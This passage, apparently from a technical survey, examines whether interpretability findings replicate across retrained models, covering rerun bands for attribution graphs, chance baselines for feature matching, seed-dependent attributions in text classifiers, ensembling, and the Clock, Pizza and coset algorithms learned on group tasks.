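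Comparing two recipes gives a stronger result for the same effort. The test uses four runs of each recipe and measures how far each of the eight is from the base. If the recipes have the same effect, the labels are arbitrary, and all 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways to assign them are equally likely. The two recipes occupy completely separate ranges in only two of these, so complete separation has probability 2/70, or about 0.029. Seeing it is evidence that the recipes differ, but doesn't show whether either one moved the model beyond its rerun band.

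### Three ways of training one model

Chen and colleagues applied the band to three methods of training a model to write function calls, which are requests to other software. Supervised fine-tuning trains on correct answers, preference optimization trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers. They also ran the supervised recipe on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different SAEs.

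| Training | Displacement between runs | Displacement from the base | Contrasts outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
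| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly moves the graph farther than a change of seed does. But the distance between two supervised runs is more than half the distance from either run to the base, so a study with only one run would have mixed a large amount of seed variation into its result.

The team's original supervised run, the fifth contrast in the first row, is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the band's average. This number measures the size of the effect but can't be used to calculate a p-value, because the six displacements all come from the same four runs. The four reruns alone guarantee only p ≤ 1/5. The team later trained 20 supervised runs. All 20 contrasts fell outside the new band, so p ≤ 1/21, just under 0.05. Supervised training that adjusted all of the model's weights, instead of the small added matrices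 used in the main experiment, also gave a result outside its own band.

The results for preference optimization are borderline. As training gets longer, the number of contrasts outside the band goes from three to one and back to three, while the average displacement barely changes (0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342). The 29-step runs all used the same data order, which may have made the band too narrow. When the team shuffled the data separately for each run, none of the four contrasts fell outside the band.

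After 29 steps each, the supervised and preference runs fall in separate ranges, which would happen by chance with probability 1/35. The team calculated this probability after seeing the data. The preference recipe also used a ten times lower learning rate, which could alone explain why it changed the graph less. The result therefore shows that the two recipes differ, but not that the training objective is the reason.

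### Inside the band

The reinforcement learning runs learned their task, with accuracy on 100 test items rising from 53 to about 89 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is 21 to 50 points). Yet all five contrasts are inside the band. Every run starts from the base model, so the base is not an independent draw and is not truly exchangeable with the runs. For the same reason, contrasts inside the band don't show that reinforcement learning left the model's internals unchanged.

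Suppose training replaces 200 of the base graph's 10,000 edges, and a different 200 in every run. Each run is then 200 replacements from the base, but two runs are 400 apart because neither has the other's changes. The base is closer to the runs than they are to each other, even though training has no consistent effect. If the base were just another run, we would expect it to be about as far from the other runs as they are from each other.

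Now suppose that half of the changes, 100 lost edges and 100 gained ones, are the same in every run. Each run is still 200 swaps from the base, but two runs are now only 200 swaps apart. The contrasts are level with the band, so the test detects nothing, even though half of the changes are reproducible. In this example, a contrast rises above the band only if more than half of the changes are common to all runs.

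The test may be less cautious on real graphs than in the example, because real edges may not change as independently. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their bound is conservative for the actual graphs. They conclude that a contrast inside the band does not rule out a change shared by all runs, and they call such a result a non-detection.

Other features of the reinforcement learning experiment may also have hidden an effect. Its band mixes runs of different lengths and one run with a different reward, which probably widens it and makes effects harder to detect. The graphs also come from general text, while the accuracy gain is on function calls. When the team repeated the measurement on function-call prompts, the displacements between runs varied about 25 times as much, and even the effect of supervised fine-tuning was no longer distinguishable from that variation. The failure to detect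 an effect of reinforcement learning on these prompts is therefore uninformative, because the measurement also missed the known effect of supervised fine-tuning.

Showing that an effect is absent, or at least negligible, requires an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would count as negligible, and then collects enough runs to rule out anything larger. Chen and colleagues set no margin and do not claim equivalence.

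### Errors that a rerun band does not catch

A property can be consistent across runs because the base model already had it. In the graph of one reinforcement learning run, the top 1 percent of active layer-22 features receive 42.9 percent of the total edge weight, compared with 42.7 percent in the base model. Randomly reassigning the run's weights among its edges gives only about 33 percent, so a researcher who looked at the trained model alone might attribute the concentration to reinforcement learning. More reruns would not reveal the mistake, because they all inherit the property from the base model. Measuring the base model in the same way lets researchers attribute only the change to training.

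The measurement can also vary for reasons unrelated to training. When the team built the base model's graph on two types of GPU, using identical weights, software and text, the two graphs differed by 0.0367, about as much as graphs from two supervised runs. In an earlier version of the study, the team had built the base graph on one type of GPU and most of the run graphs on another. The number of preference contrasts outside the band then rose from zero at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. The pattern disappeared when the team rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim.

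Rounding caused a similar error. An earlier draft put supervised fine-tuning 30.7 standard deviations from the band on another similarity measure. The team had stored that measure to four decimal places, and it had only three distinct values across the pairs of runs, so its standard deviation was smaller than the rounding step. They now score a measure only if its spread between runs is larger than that step.

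Even a correctly detected displacement does not show that the model computes its answers differently. Most of the edge weight that supervised fine-tuning removed had led into one layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, spaces and markup. But when the team ablated the layer-14 features, the effect on that layer-22 feature was no weaker in the fine-tuned model (a rise of 5.7 percent) than in the base model (4.9 percent). Training had made the features at the two ends of an edge less active together without removing the influence of one on the other.

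A larger experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, also failed to support a change of mechanism. On 4,816 new prompts, the team took the layer-14 features that had edges only in the fine-tuned model's graph and replaced their activations with those from other prompts. On average, this changed the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much as doing the same to random features, so the features do affect the output. If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism from them, replacing them should have had a larger effect in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, relative to replacing the features found only in the base model's graph. The relative effect was slightly smaller in the fine-tuned model, both in graphs of 5,000 edges and in graphs of 10,000. At 2,000 edges, the comparison failed a preliminary check. The team now claims only that the structure changed and has stopped using the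 word "rewiring".

### How similar the best match is by luck

To test a claimed regularity, a researcher needs the chance-match baseline. This baseline has a simple approximate formula when the researcher is matching directions in activation space, such as the dictionary entries of an SAE. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

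To compare a fixed direction in d dimensions with a random one, we can rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 768, the number of activations per layer in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the distribution is close to a bell curve.

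A search looks at the best of many candidates, not at one. The chance that a bell-curve variable exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among m random directions, the number beyond t is therefore about m·e^(−t²/2). The best candidate lies near the point where this number drops to one, which is t = √(2 ln m). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

best cosine by luck ≈ √(2 ln m / d).

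For a dictionary of m = 24,576 directions in d = 768 dimensions, the formula gives √(20.2/768), or about 0.16. This is slightly high; a more exact calculation gives about 0.15. By either estimate, the best chance match is at least four times as similar as a typical random pair. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives the baseline from the exact statistics of ranked values, and the result is within 0.03 percent of simulations for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

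The baseline depends heavily on the dimension, so raw similarities from different models are not comparable. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, Liu found an average best-match cosine of 0.73 between SAEs trained with different seeds, 2.44 times the level of random dictionaries. With 768 dimensions and 24,576 candidates, the same 0.73 would be about five times the random level. (How much SAEs vary on a fixed model is a separate question.)

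The same problem arises when a researcher matches attention heads or neurons by correlating their behavior on a set of inputs. The number of independent inputs takes the place of d. With 100 prompts, the best match among 144 unrelated heads typically has a correlation of nearly 0.3.

Random directions are a lenient standard because real activations do not fill their space evenly. If most of the variation lies in 100 of the 768 dimensions, two unrelated features are both likely to lie there, and the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.16, so a match of 0.4 would be unremarkable. Features from an untrained network can be a stricter standard because they share the architecture and the inputs.

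Once a researcher has a suitable threshold, they count the runs that pass it. Suppose a feature has a match above the threshold in all ten retrained models. A recipe that produced the feature in only 74 percent of its runs would still give ten successes in a row about 5 percent of the time. So at the usual 95 percent confidence, the researcher can't rule out that the recipe fails in about one run in four. To rule out a failure rate above one in twenty, they would need 59 runs without a failure.

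## Predictions and input attributions of retrained classifiers

Models' predictions are the simplest thing to compare across training runs, because comparing them requires no interpretability method. Feature attributions are the next simplest, because comparing them doesn't require matching heads or neurons between runs.

### Equal scores on the test set

Developers usually validate a classifier on examples held out at random from the same source as its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how classifiers that pass this check can still differ. Let P be the distribution of the training data, and let F* be the set of functions the network could compute with close to the minimum expected error on P. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of F*. Validation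 shows that the trained model belongs to F*, but not which member it is. This matters when the members of F* behave differently on data unlike the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the wrong solution fits the training data best. They cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink does predict the label in that data, so every well-trained copy should use it and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In an underspecified pipeline, both good and bad solutions fit the data, and the seed can determine which one a run learns. Showing underspecification therefore requires a wide spread between runs on new data, not just a drop in the average.

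D'Amour and colleagues train the same model repeatedly, confirm that held-out scores agree, and then apply stress tests, which are evaluations that each probe one specific requirement. A stratified test compares performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images with added noise. A contrastive test edits single inputs and checks whether the output responds as it should. They found underspecification in every application they tried, from medical imaging to prediction from health records. The spread in gender bias among the MultiBERTs is a similar result.

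McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average.

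McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. A model using it would conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Over all the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, it ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of HANS.

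A researcher who fine-tuned BERT only once could thus have reported either that it has some grasp of who did what to whom or that it has none. The result also qualifies Yang and Park's finding that the fine-tuning seed usually matters less than the pretraining seed, since here the fine-tuning seed accounted for all the variation. Both studies are dated. BERT is tiny by current standards, and its HANS scores don't show how a recent model handles such sentences, but the experimental design is still useful.

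### How much of the variation is noise

Some differences between runs would vanish on a larger test set. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

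The lucky runs had been lucky on particular images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of runs and another by 60.7 percent. If errors on the two were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 percent. When nearly all pairs of images behave like this, a run resembles a series of separate coin flips, one per image, and no run is better in general. In terms of the variance components described earlier, the run term is close to zero and the residual causes most of the spread. Jordan estimates the run term by subtracting the residual part from the observed variance:

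σ²(run) ≈ n/(n − 1) · [Var(test error) − (1/n²)·Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)],

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. The standard deviation between runs is 0.149 points on the test set, but only 0.033 points by this estimate.

For a task with two classes, the error rate of a single run is enough to estimate how much the test score varies between runs. Suppose that, among inputs that a fraction q of runs label positive, a fraction q really are positive, as is approximately true of ordinary trained networks. The average error rate on these inputs is then q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), and the variance of a run's error on each input is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If errors are independent across inputs, the variance of the test score is the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. A classifier with a 5 percent error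 rate on 10,000 examples would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs from this source alone.

By Jordan's argument, a slightly higher score on an ordinary test set does not show that one seed produced a better classifier. The argument does not explain why HANS scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Even if a HANS category had only 100 examples, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too small to produce that range. The runs must have differed systematically, with each tending to get many examples right or wrong together.

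Jordan found the same exception in 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Some fine-tuning is also unstable on ordinary data. For BERT-large on a paraphrase task, nearly all of the spread was real (an estimated 2.08 points, against 2.24 observed). For BERT-base, the version in the HANS study, most of it was noise (an estimated 0.21 points were real, against 0.80 observed).

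Runs with equal average accuracy can also classify individual inputs differently. After 128 passes through the data, two of Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs disagreed on about 5 percent of the test images. An attribution explains one decision on one input, so averaging over a larger test set does not resolve these disagreements.

### Two inputs with the same information

Attribution methods measure how the output responds to a change in the input, and training may constrain this response very little. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, like readings from two perfect thermometers in the same room, and that the target y equals their common value. A linear model

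ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

has zero loss whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Let model A have weights (1, 0) and model B have weights (0, 1). They make identical predictions on all the data. If the attribution of an input is the change in output when we set that input to zero, it equals the weight times the input. Model A then gives all the credit to x₁, and model B gives it all to x₂.

Even the signs of the attributions can conflict between models. Weights of (3, −2) and (−2, 3) also fit perfectly, but when both thermometers read 1, the first model's attributions are +3 and −2, and the second model's are −2 and +3.

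The seed can determine which of these models training produces. Because the two inputs are equal, the squared loss has the same gradient for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount and their difference stays constant. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.1, 0.9). A small penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, would bring both runs close to (0.5, 0.5). How much the attributions vary therefore depends on the recipe as well as the data.

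Both attributions are nevertheless correct, because the two models are different functions that give the same output whenever x₁ = x₂. A contrastive stress test separates them. If someone unplugs the second thermometer, so that the input is (1, 0), model A still outputs 1 and model B outputs 0, as the attributions imply.

Perfect copies are rare, but strong correlation has a similar effect. If x₁ and x₂ have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, and y is their average, model A and model B each explain 99.5 percent of the variance in y. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel prove more generally that, for linear models with a penalty on large weights and a fixed tolerance in the loss, the range of possible weights on an input widens as its covariance with another input grows.

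### When predictions agree and explanations do not

Brunet and colleagues use the term "explanatory multiplicity" for cases where about equally good models give different explanations for the same input. They are concerned with automated decisions about credit and insurance, where an applicant might learn that a feature of their application counted in their favor when an equally accurate model would have counted it against them. They measure attributions with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all possible subsets of the other features.

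Brunet and colleagues show why disagreement in predictions between retrained models does not reliably indicate disagreement in explanations. A company that retrains its model a few times and distrusts the explanations only where the predictions vary can therefore miss other explanations that change between runs. A prediction is the height of a function at one point, whereas an attribution depends on the function's shape around that point. Two curves can cross at a point where their slopes differ, and parallel curves have the same slope at different heights.

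One experiment used 200 small networks that differed only in their random seeds and were trained on an artificial problem with two inputs. The best 3 percent all had validation accuracy between 93.3 and 93.6 percent. At some points in the input space, these networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

### Attributions of retrained text classifiers

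Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, measured the effect of the random seed on an older type of text classifier, which has a single attention layer that assigns a weight to each word. They trained ten models per task and explained them using attention weights, gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two models classified a text correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Attention weights showed a similar pattern across 100 seeds.

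Madhyastha and Jain assume that if a model performs well, the factors behind its decisions should be about the same across seeds. The thermometer models violate this assumption even though their explanations are correct. The text classifiers also did not perform equally well, since the accuracy of the convolutional networks had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across seeds.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four pretrained language models twice on each of four datasets, with different starting weights for the layers on top. They considered only texts on which both runs made the same prediction. For each text, they took the quarter of the words with the highest attributions in each run and computed the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, the measure Chen and colleagues used for graph edges. They also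 made the same comparison between a trained model and a copy whose top layers had random weights.

| Attribution method | Overlap of two trained runs | Overlap of a trained run and a copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients (gradients added up along a path from a blank input) | 56% | 50% |
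| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65 percent means the two runs share about 79 percent of their top words. Two random selections would overlap by about 14 percent, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance. But for the plain gradient, a copy of the trained model whose top layers have learned nothing about the task agrees with the trained model just as well as a second trained model does, so that agreement can't be evidence of what the classifier learned from the task. It may come from the pretrained layers below, which kept their weights in the copy. The two comparisons differ clearly only for SHAP.

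Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause of the disagreement. A film review may contain several words of praise, any one of which would be enough to classify it correctly, so two models can rely on different words.

If word attributions vary between runs because some words are redundant, larger units should give more stable explanations, since one sentence can contain several of the redundant words. *More Than Words* (2021) reports that sentence attributions were usually more stable across starting weights than word attributions, although not on every dataset. In one comparison, two runs ranked the same sentences in the top quarter in 53 percent of cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In a four-sentence text, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random picks would match a quarter of the time.

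How much attributions vary between training runs also depends on the attribution method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared methods on the same ten MultiBERTs and found that ALTI, which tracks how words mix as they pass through the layers, gave more consistent attributions than gradient methods. This doesn't show that ALTI is more accurate, since a method that always highlighted the longest word would agree perfectly across seeds.

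In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert took more care to compare models of equal quality. They trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces, and kept the 100 most accurate. The best and worst of these did not differ significantly. They generated explanations only for texts that all 100 models put in the same class.

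For one text of 51 words, Bogaert and colleagues listed the seven most important words according to each model. When training adjusted only the final classifier, the 100 lists contained only ten different words in total. When training adjusted the whole network, most of the 51 words appeared on at least one list. The text and the attribution method were the same in both cases, which suggests that the difference comes from the models. The lists could still exaggerate how much the models differ if the method turns small changes in the weights into large changes in the ranking.

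### Faulty method or different models

Researchers often treat disagreement between seeds as a failure of the attribution method. They base this on implementation invariance, the principle that a method should give the same attributions to two networks if the networks give the same output for every possible input. Zafar and colleagues apply this principle to retrained classifiers and conclude that the methods fail.

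But the principle requires agreement on all inputs, and retrained classifiers agree on only most of the inputs in a test set. The thermometer models agree on every example in their data but differ when even one reading is missing. Methods that delete words also test the classifier on unusual inputs, since a review with half its words removed is unlike anything in the training data. Jordan's results suggest that retrained models differ more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, so disagreement between their attributions doesn't prove that the method is faulty.

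A better test of the method is whether each explanation is right about its own model. Zafar and colleagues deleted words in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to delete 10 percent of the words in SHAP's order, 46 percent in the gradient's order and 58 percent in random order. SHAP evidently found words that mattered to that model. But attributions also beat random order on the copies with random top layers, so this score needs its own baseline.

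A more informative test would be to exchange the explanations, deleting from the second model's input the words that were most important to the first. If the second model's prediction changes after as few deletions as with its own list, both lists matter to both models, and the attributions have exaggerated the difference. If it takes many more deletions, the two models rely on different words. LIME and SHAP draw random samples, so a researcher would first have to rerun them on a fixed model to see how much of the disagreement comes from the sampling.

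A real difference between models is harmless if the explanation only describes the model, but it matters when scientists use a model to learn about the world. *But Are You Sure?* warns that if several models are close to optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that generated the data. For example, Model A is not evidence that the room's temperature is more closely related to the first thermometer than to the second.

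### Averaging over retrained models

If explanations depend on the seed, one remedy is to average over seeds. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights. They combined the networks into ensembles and compared the explanations of ensembles that shared no networks.

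Ley and colleagues' strictest measure is how often two explanations have the same top five features with the same signs. The table gives this rate for SmoothGrad. The last column is for ensembles that they enlarged without training more networks from scratch. They joined pairs of networks by a path of low loss, took more networks from along the path, and added small random changes to the weights.

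| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Enlarged ensembles of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Credit default | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |

Ensembles helped on every dataset, but with 70 or 90 features even the best ones rarely agreed on all five. The rates for single networks may be worse than in normal practice. Ley and colleagues left out dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because these might have made the networks more alike. Such a penalty does make the thermometer models more alike.

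An average explanation may not describe any actual model. The average of models A and B gives each thermometer half the credit, which is wrong for both models. The average also hides how much the models disagree, so a reader can't tell whether every model uses both thermometers or each uses just one. Bogaert and colleagues constructed pairs of explanations that rank the words very differently but have the same average.

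This objection is weaker against Ley and colleagues, because they average the models as well as the explanations. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is itself a model, and its gradients and Shapley values are the averages of its members' gradients and Shapley values. The average attribution is therefore exactly right for the ensemble. The objection does apply to a lender that decides with one network but explains the decision with attributions averaged over twenty, because those attributions describe a model that did not make the decision.

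Madhyastha and Jain keep a running average of the weights within a single training run and put it back into the network after each pass through the data. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72 percent on average and made the explanations more alike. In one case, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.9 percent for convolutional networks that classify medical records of diabetes patients. Weight averaging changes the training procedure, so the more stable explanations are of new models and do not show which of the earlier explanations were right.

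### Retraining an insider-threat detector

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, November 2026) shows that even completing a replication on retrained models can be hard. The study examined language models that flag unusual days in employees' activity logs. Each model reads a day's log as text, and the anomaly score is high if the model predicts the text poorly. The explanations are internal features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), chosen because they are more active on days when an employee misused their access.

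Angdembay tests an explanation by removing its five features and comparing the effect on the model's predictions with that of a control edit, which is as similar as possible but leaves the features intact. Similarity depends on how the distance between two edits is measured, so Angdembay calculates how far this measure would have to shift before the difference between removal and control disappeared. If this shift, called the tipping radius, is small, the conclusion is fragile. In a detector with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned with seed 42 on simulated logs, the radius was small for the typical case with a measurable effect.

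Angdembay then tested detectors retrained with three more seeds against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria included a median radius of at most 0.5 and at least ten cases with a measurable effect under each of two standard distance measures. The detector trained with seed 44 replicated the result, meeting all the criteria with 13 and 11 such cases and median radii of 0.17 and 0.15. The other two detectors did not contradict the result, but they had too few cases (4 and 3 for seed 43, 8 and 9 for seed 45), so Angdembay classed their tests as uninformative.

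The fragility of the explanations replicated across the detectors, but this doesn't show that each detector had the same explanation. Every retrained detector also got its own newly trained SAE and its own five features, so a difference between seeds could come from the SAE as well as from the detector. Angdembay could construct the controls the method needs for 196 of 600 cases with seed 42, but for only 64 to 73 with each of the other seeds. If the four runs are exchangeable, seed 42 had a one in four chance of having the highest count, so this is weak evidence that the original detector was unusual.

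Without the minimum of ten cases, seed 45 would have counted as a second replication. It had median radii of 0.09 and 0.08 and met the other conditions, but it had only eight cases under one measure and nine under the other.

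## Small tasks where the learned algorithm can be read

When an attribution method gives different explanations for two retrained classifiers, it is hard to tell whether the models differ, because nobody knows exactly what either one computes. Some researchers therefore train small networks on tasks simple enough that they can work out the whole learned algorithm. These networks take little compute to train, so one team can train hundreds and see which parts of the algorithm recur.

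### Adding on a circle

The most studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms that both reach perfect accuracy.

Both algorithms first place each number a on a circle, at an angle of k·a·360/59 degrees, where the whole number k is the frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies and adds up their results. The algorithms differ in how they combine the two input points. This is easiest to see on a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour takes up 30 degrees.

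The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 lies at 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, where 1 lies. The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it needs the identity cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, which requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this multiplication because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input.

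The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For some sums the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, but doubling then adds a full turn and the answer stays the same. The network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because cos 2t is close to |cos t| − |sin t|, and two ordinary units can compute an absolute value. In this example the approximation gives 27 degrees, which is still closest to hour 1.

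For each candidate answer c, with w = 360k/n for addition modulo n, the two algorithms produce the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle. This factor is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1 on the clock. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, the factor is zero and the midpoint contains no information about the answer.

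A Pizza network needs several frequencies to compensate for this weakness, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one frequency's circle are usually closer on another's. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks was 32.8 percent accurate with only one circle left in place and 91.4 percent accurate with three. Their main example of a Clock network reached perfect accuracy with three circles.

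### Which algorithm a run learns

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort trained networks automatically. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza network should have a low value, because its score depends strongly on how far apart the inputs are. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to a small change in either input's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input in the network). It is close to 100 percent for a Pizza network, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings.

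A network whose attention was held constant had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.4 percent, compared with 0.85 and 33.4 percent for a network with ordinary attention. In one isolated circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. This confirms the diagnosis that the network used the Pizza algorithm.

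The team then trained many networks between these two extremes by mixing constant and ordinary attention in random proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention learned Pizza, and those with a share above a fairly sharp threshold learned Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, which favors Pizza because it does not need attention to multiply. Some networks near the threshold may combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

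These sweeps changed the recipe from run to run, so they mainly support a claim about how attention and width affect which algorithm the model learns. Zhong and colleagues also report that the starting weights can affect which algorithm appears, but the sweeps do not measure how often that happens when the recipe stays the same.

The two algorithms also cover only part of what the networks learned. Of the one-layer runs with perfect accuracy, 34 percent passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 percent among networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left most of these unexplained.

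### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are essentially rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm. The general algorithm has three steps.

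1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

If c is the right answer, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For S5, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The sign alone would leave 60 candidates tied, but the standard representation, which uses 4×4 matrices, separates all 120.

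Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but the representations the networks learned varied. Across 50 seeds on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. The team calls this "weak universality", meaning that all runs learn circuits from one family, but which circuits they learn varies. The results contradict "strong universality", under which every run would learn the same circuits.

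*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers a proof that networks trained on this task learn irreducible representations. But according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, researchers still cannot tell which ones a network will learn until they have trained it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks track where individual cards go, and the only matrices they multiply are the one-by-one matrices of the sign representation.

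Suppose a neuron has to determine whether two rearrangements together move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first rearrangement moves that card to some position i, and the second moves the card in some position j to position 1. The card ends up in position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the value of j from the value of i. The result is zero only if i = j.

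A unit of this type also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The card has reached position 1 only when both neurons output zero. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and checking all of them identifies the combined rearrangement. The rearrangements that leave card 5 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S5. Those that move it to another given position form a coset of that subgroup, so Stander and colleagues call the mechanism a coset circuit. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups.

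Much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits this account equally well. A network could score each candidate by counting the cards it sends to the same place as the correct answer does. This count equals the number of cards that stay put when we apply the correct answer and then undo the candidate. In the standard representation, the trace of a rearrangement is one less than the number of cards it leaves in place. A network that only counts shared cosets would produce the scores that the matrix algorithm predicts, up to a constant.

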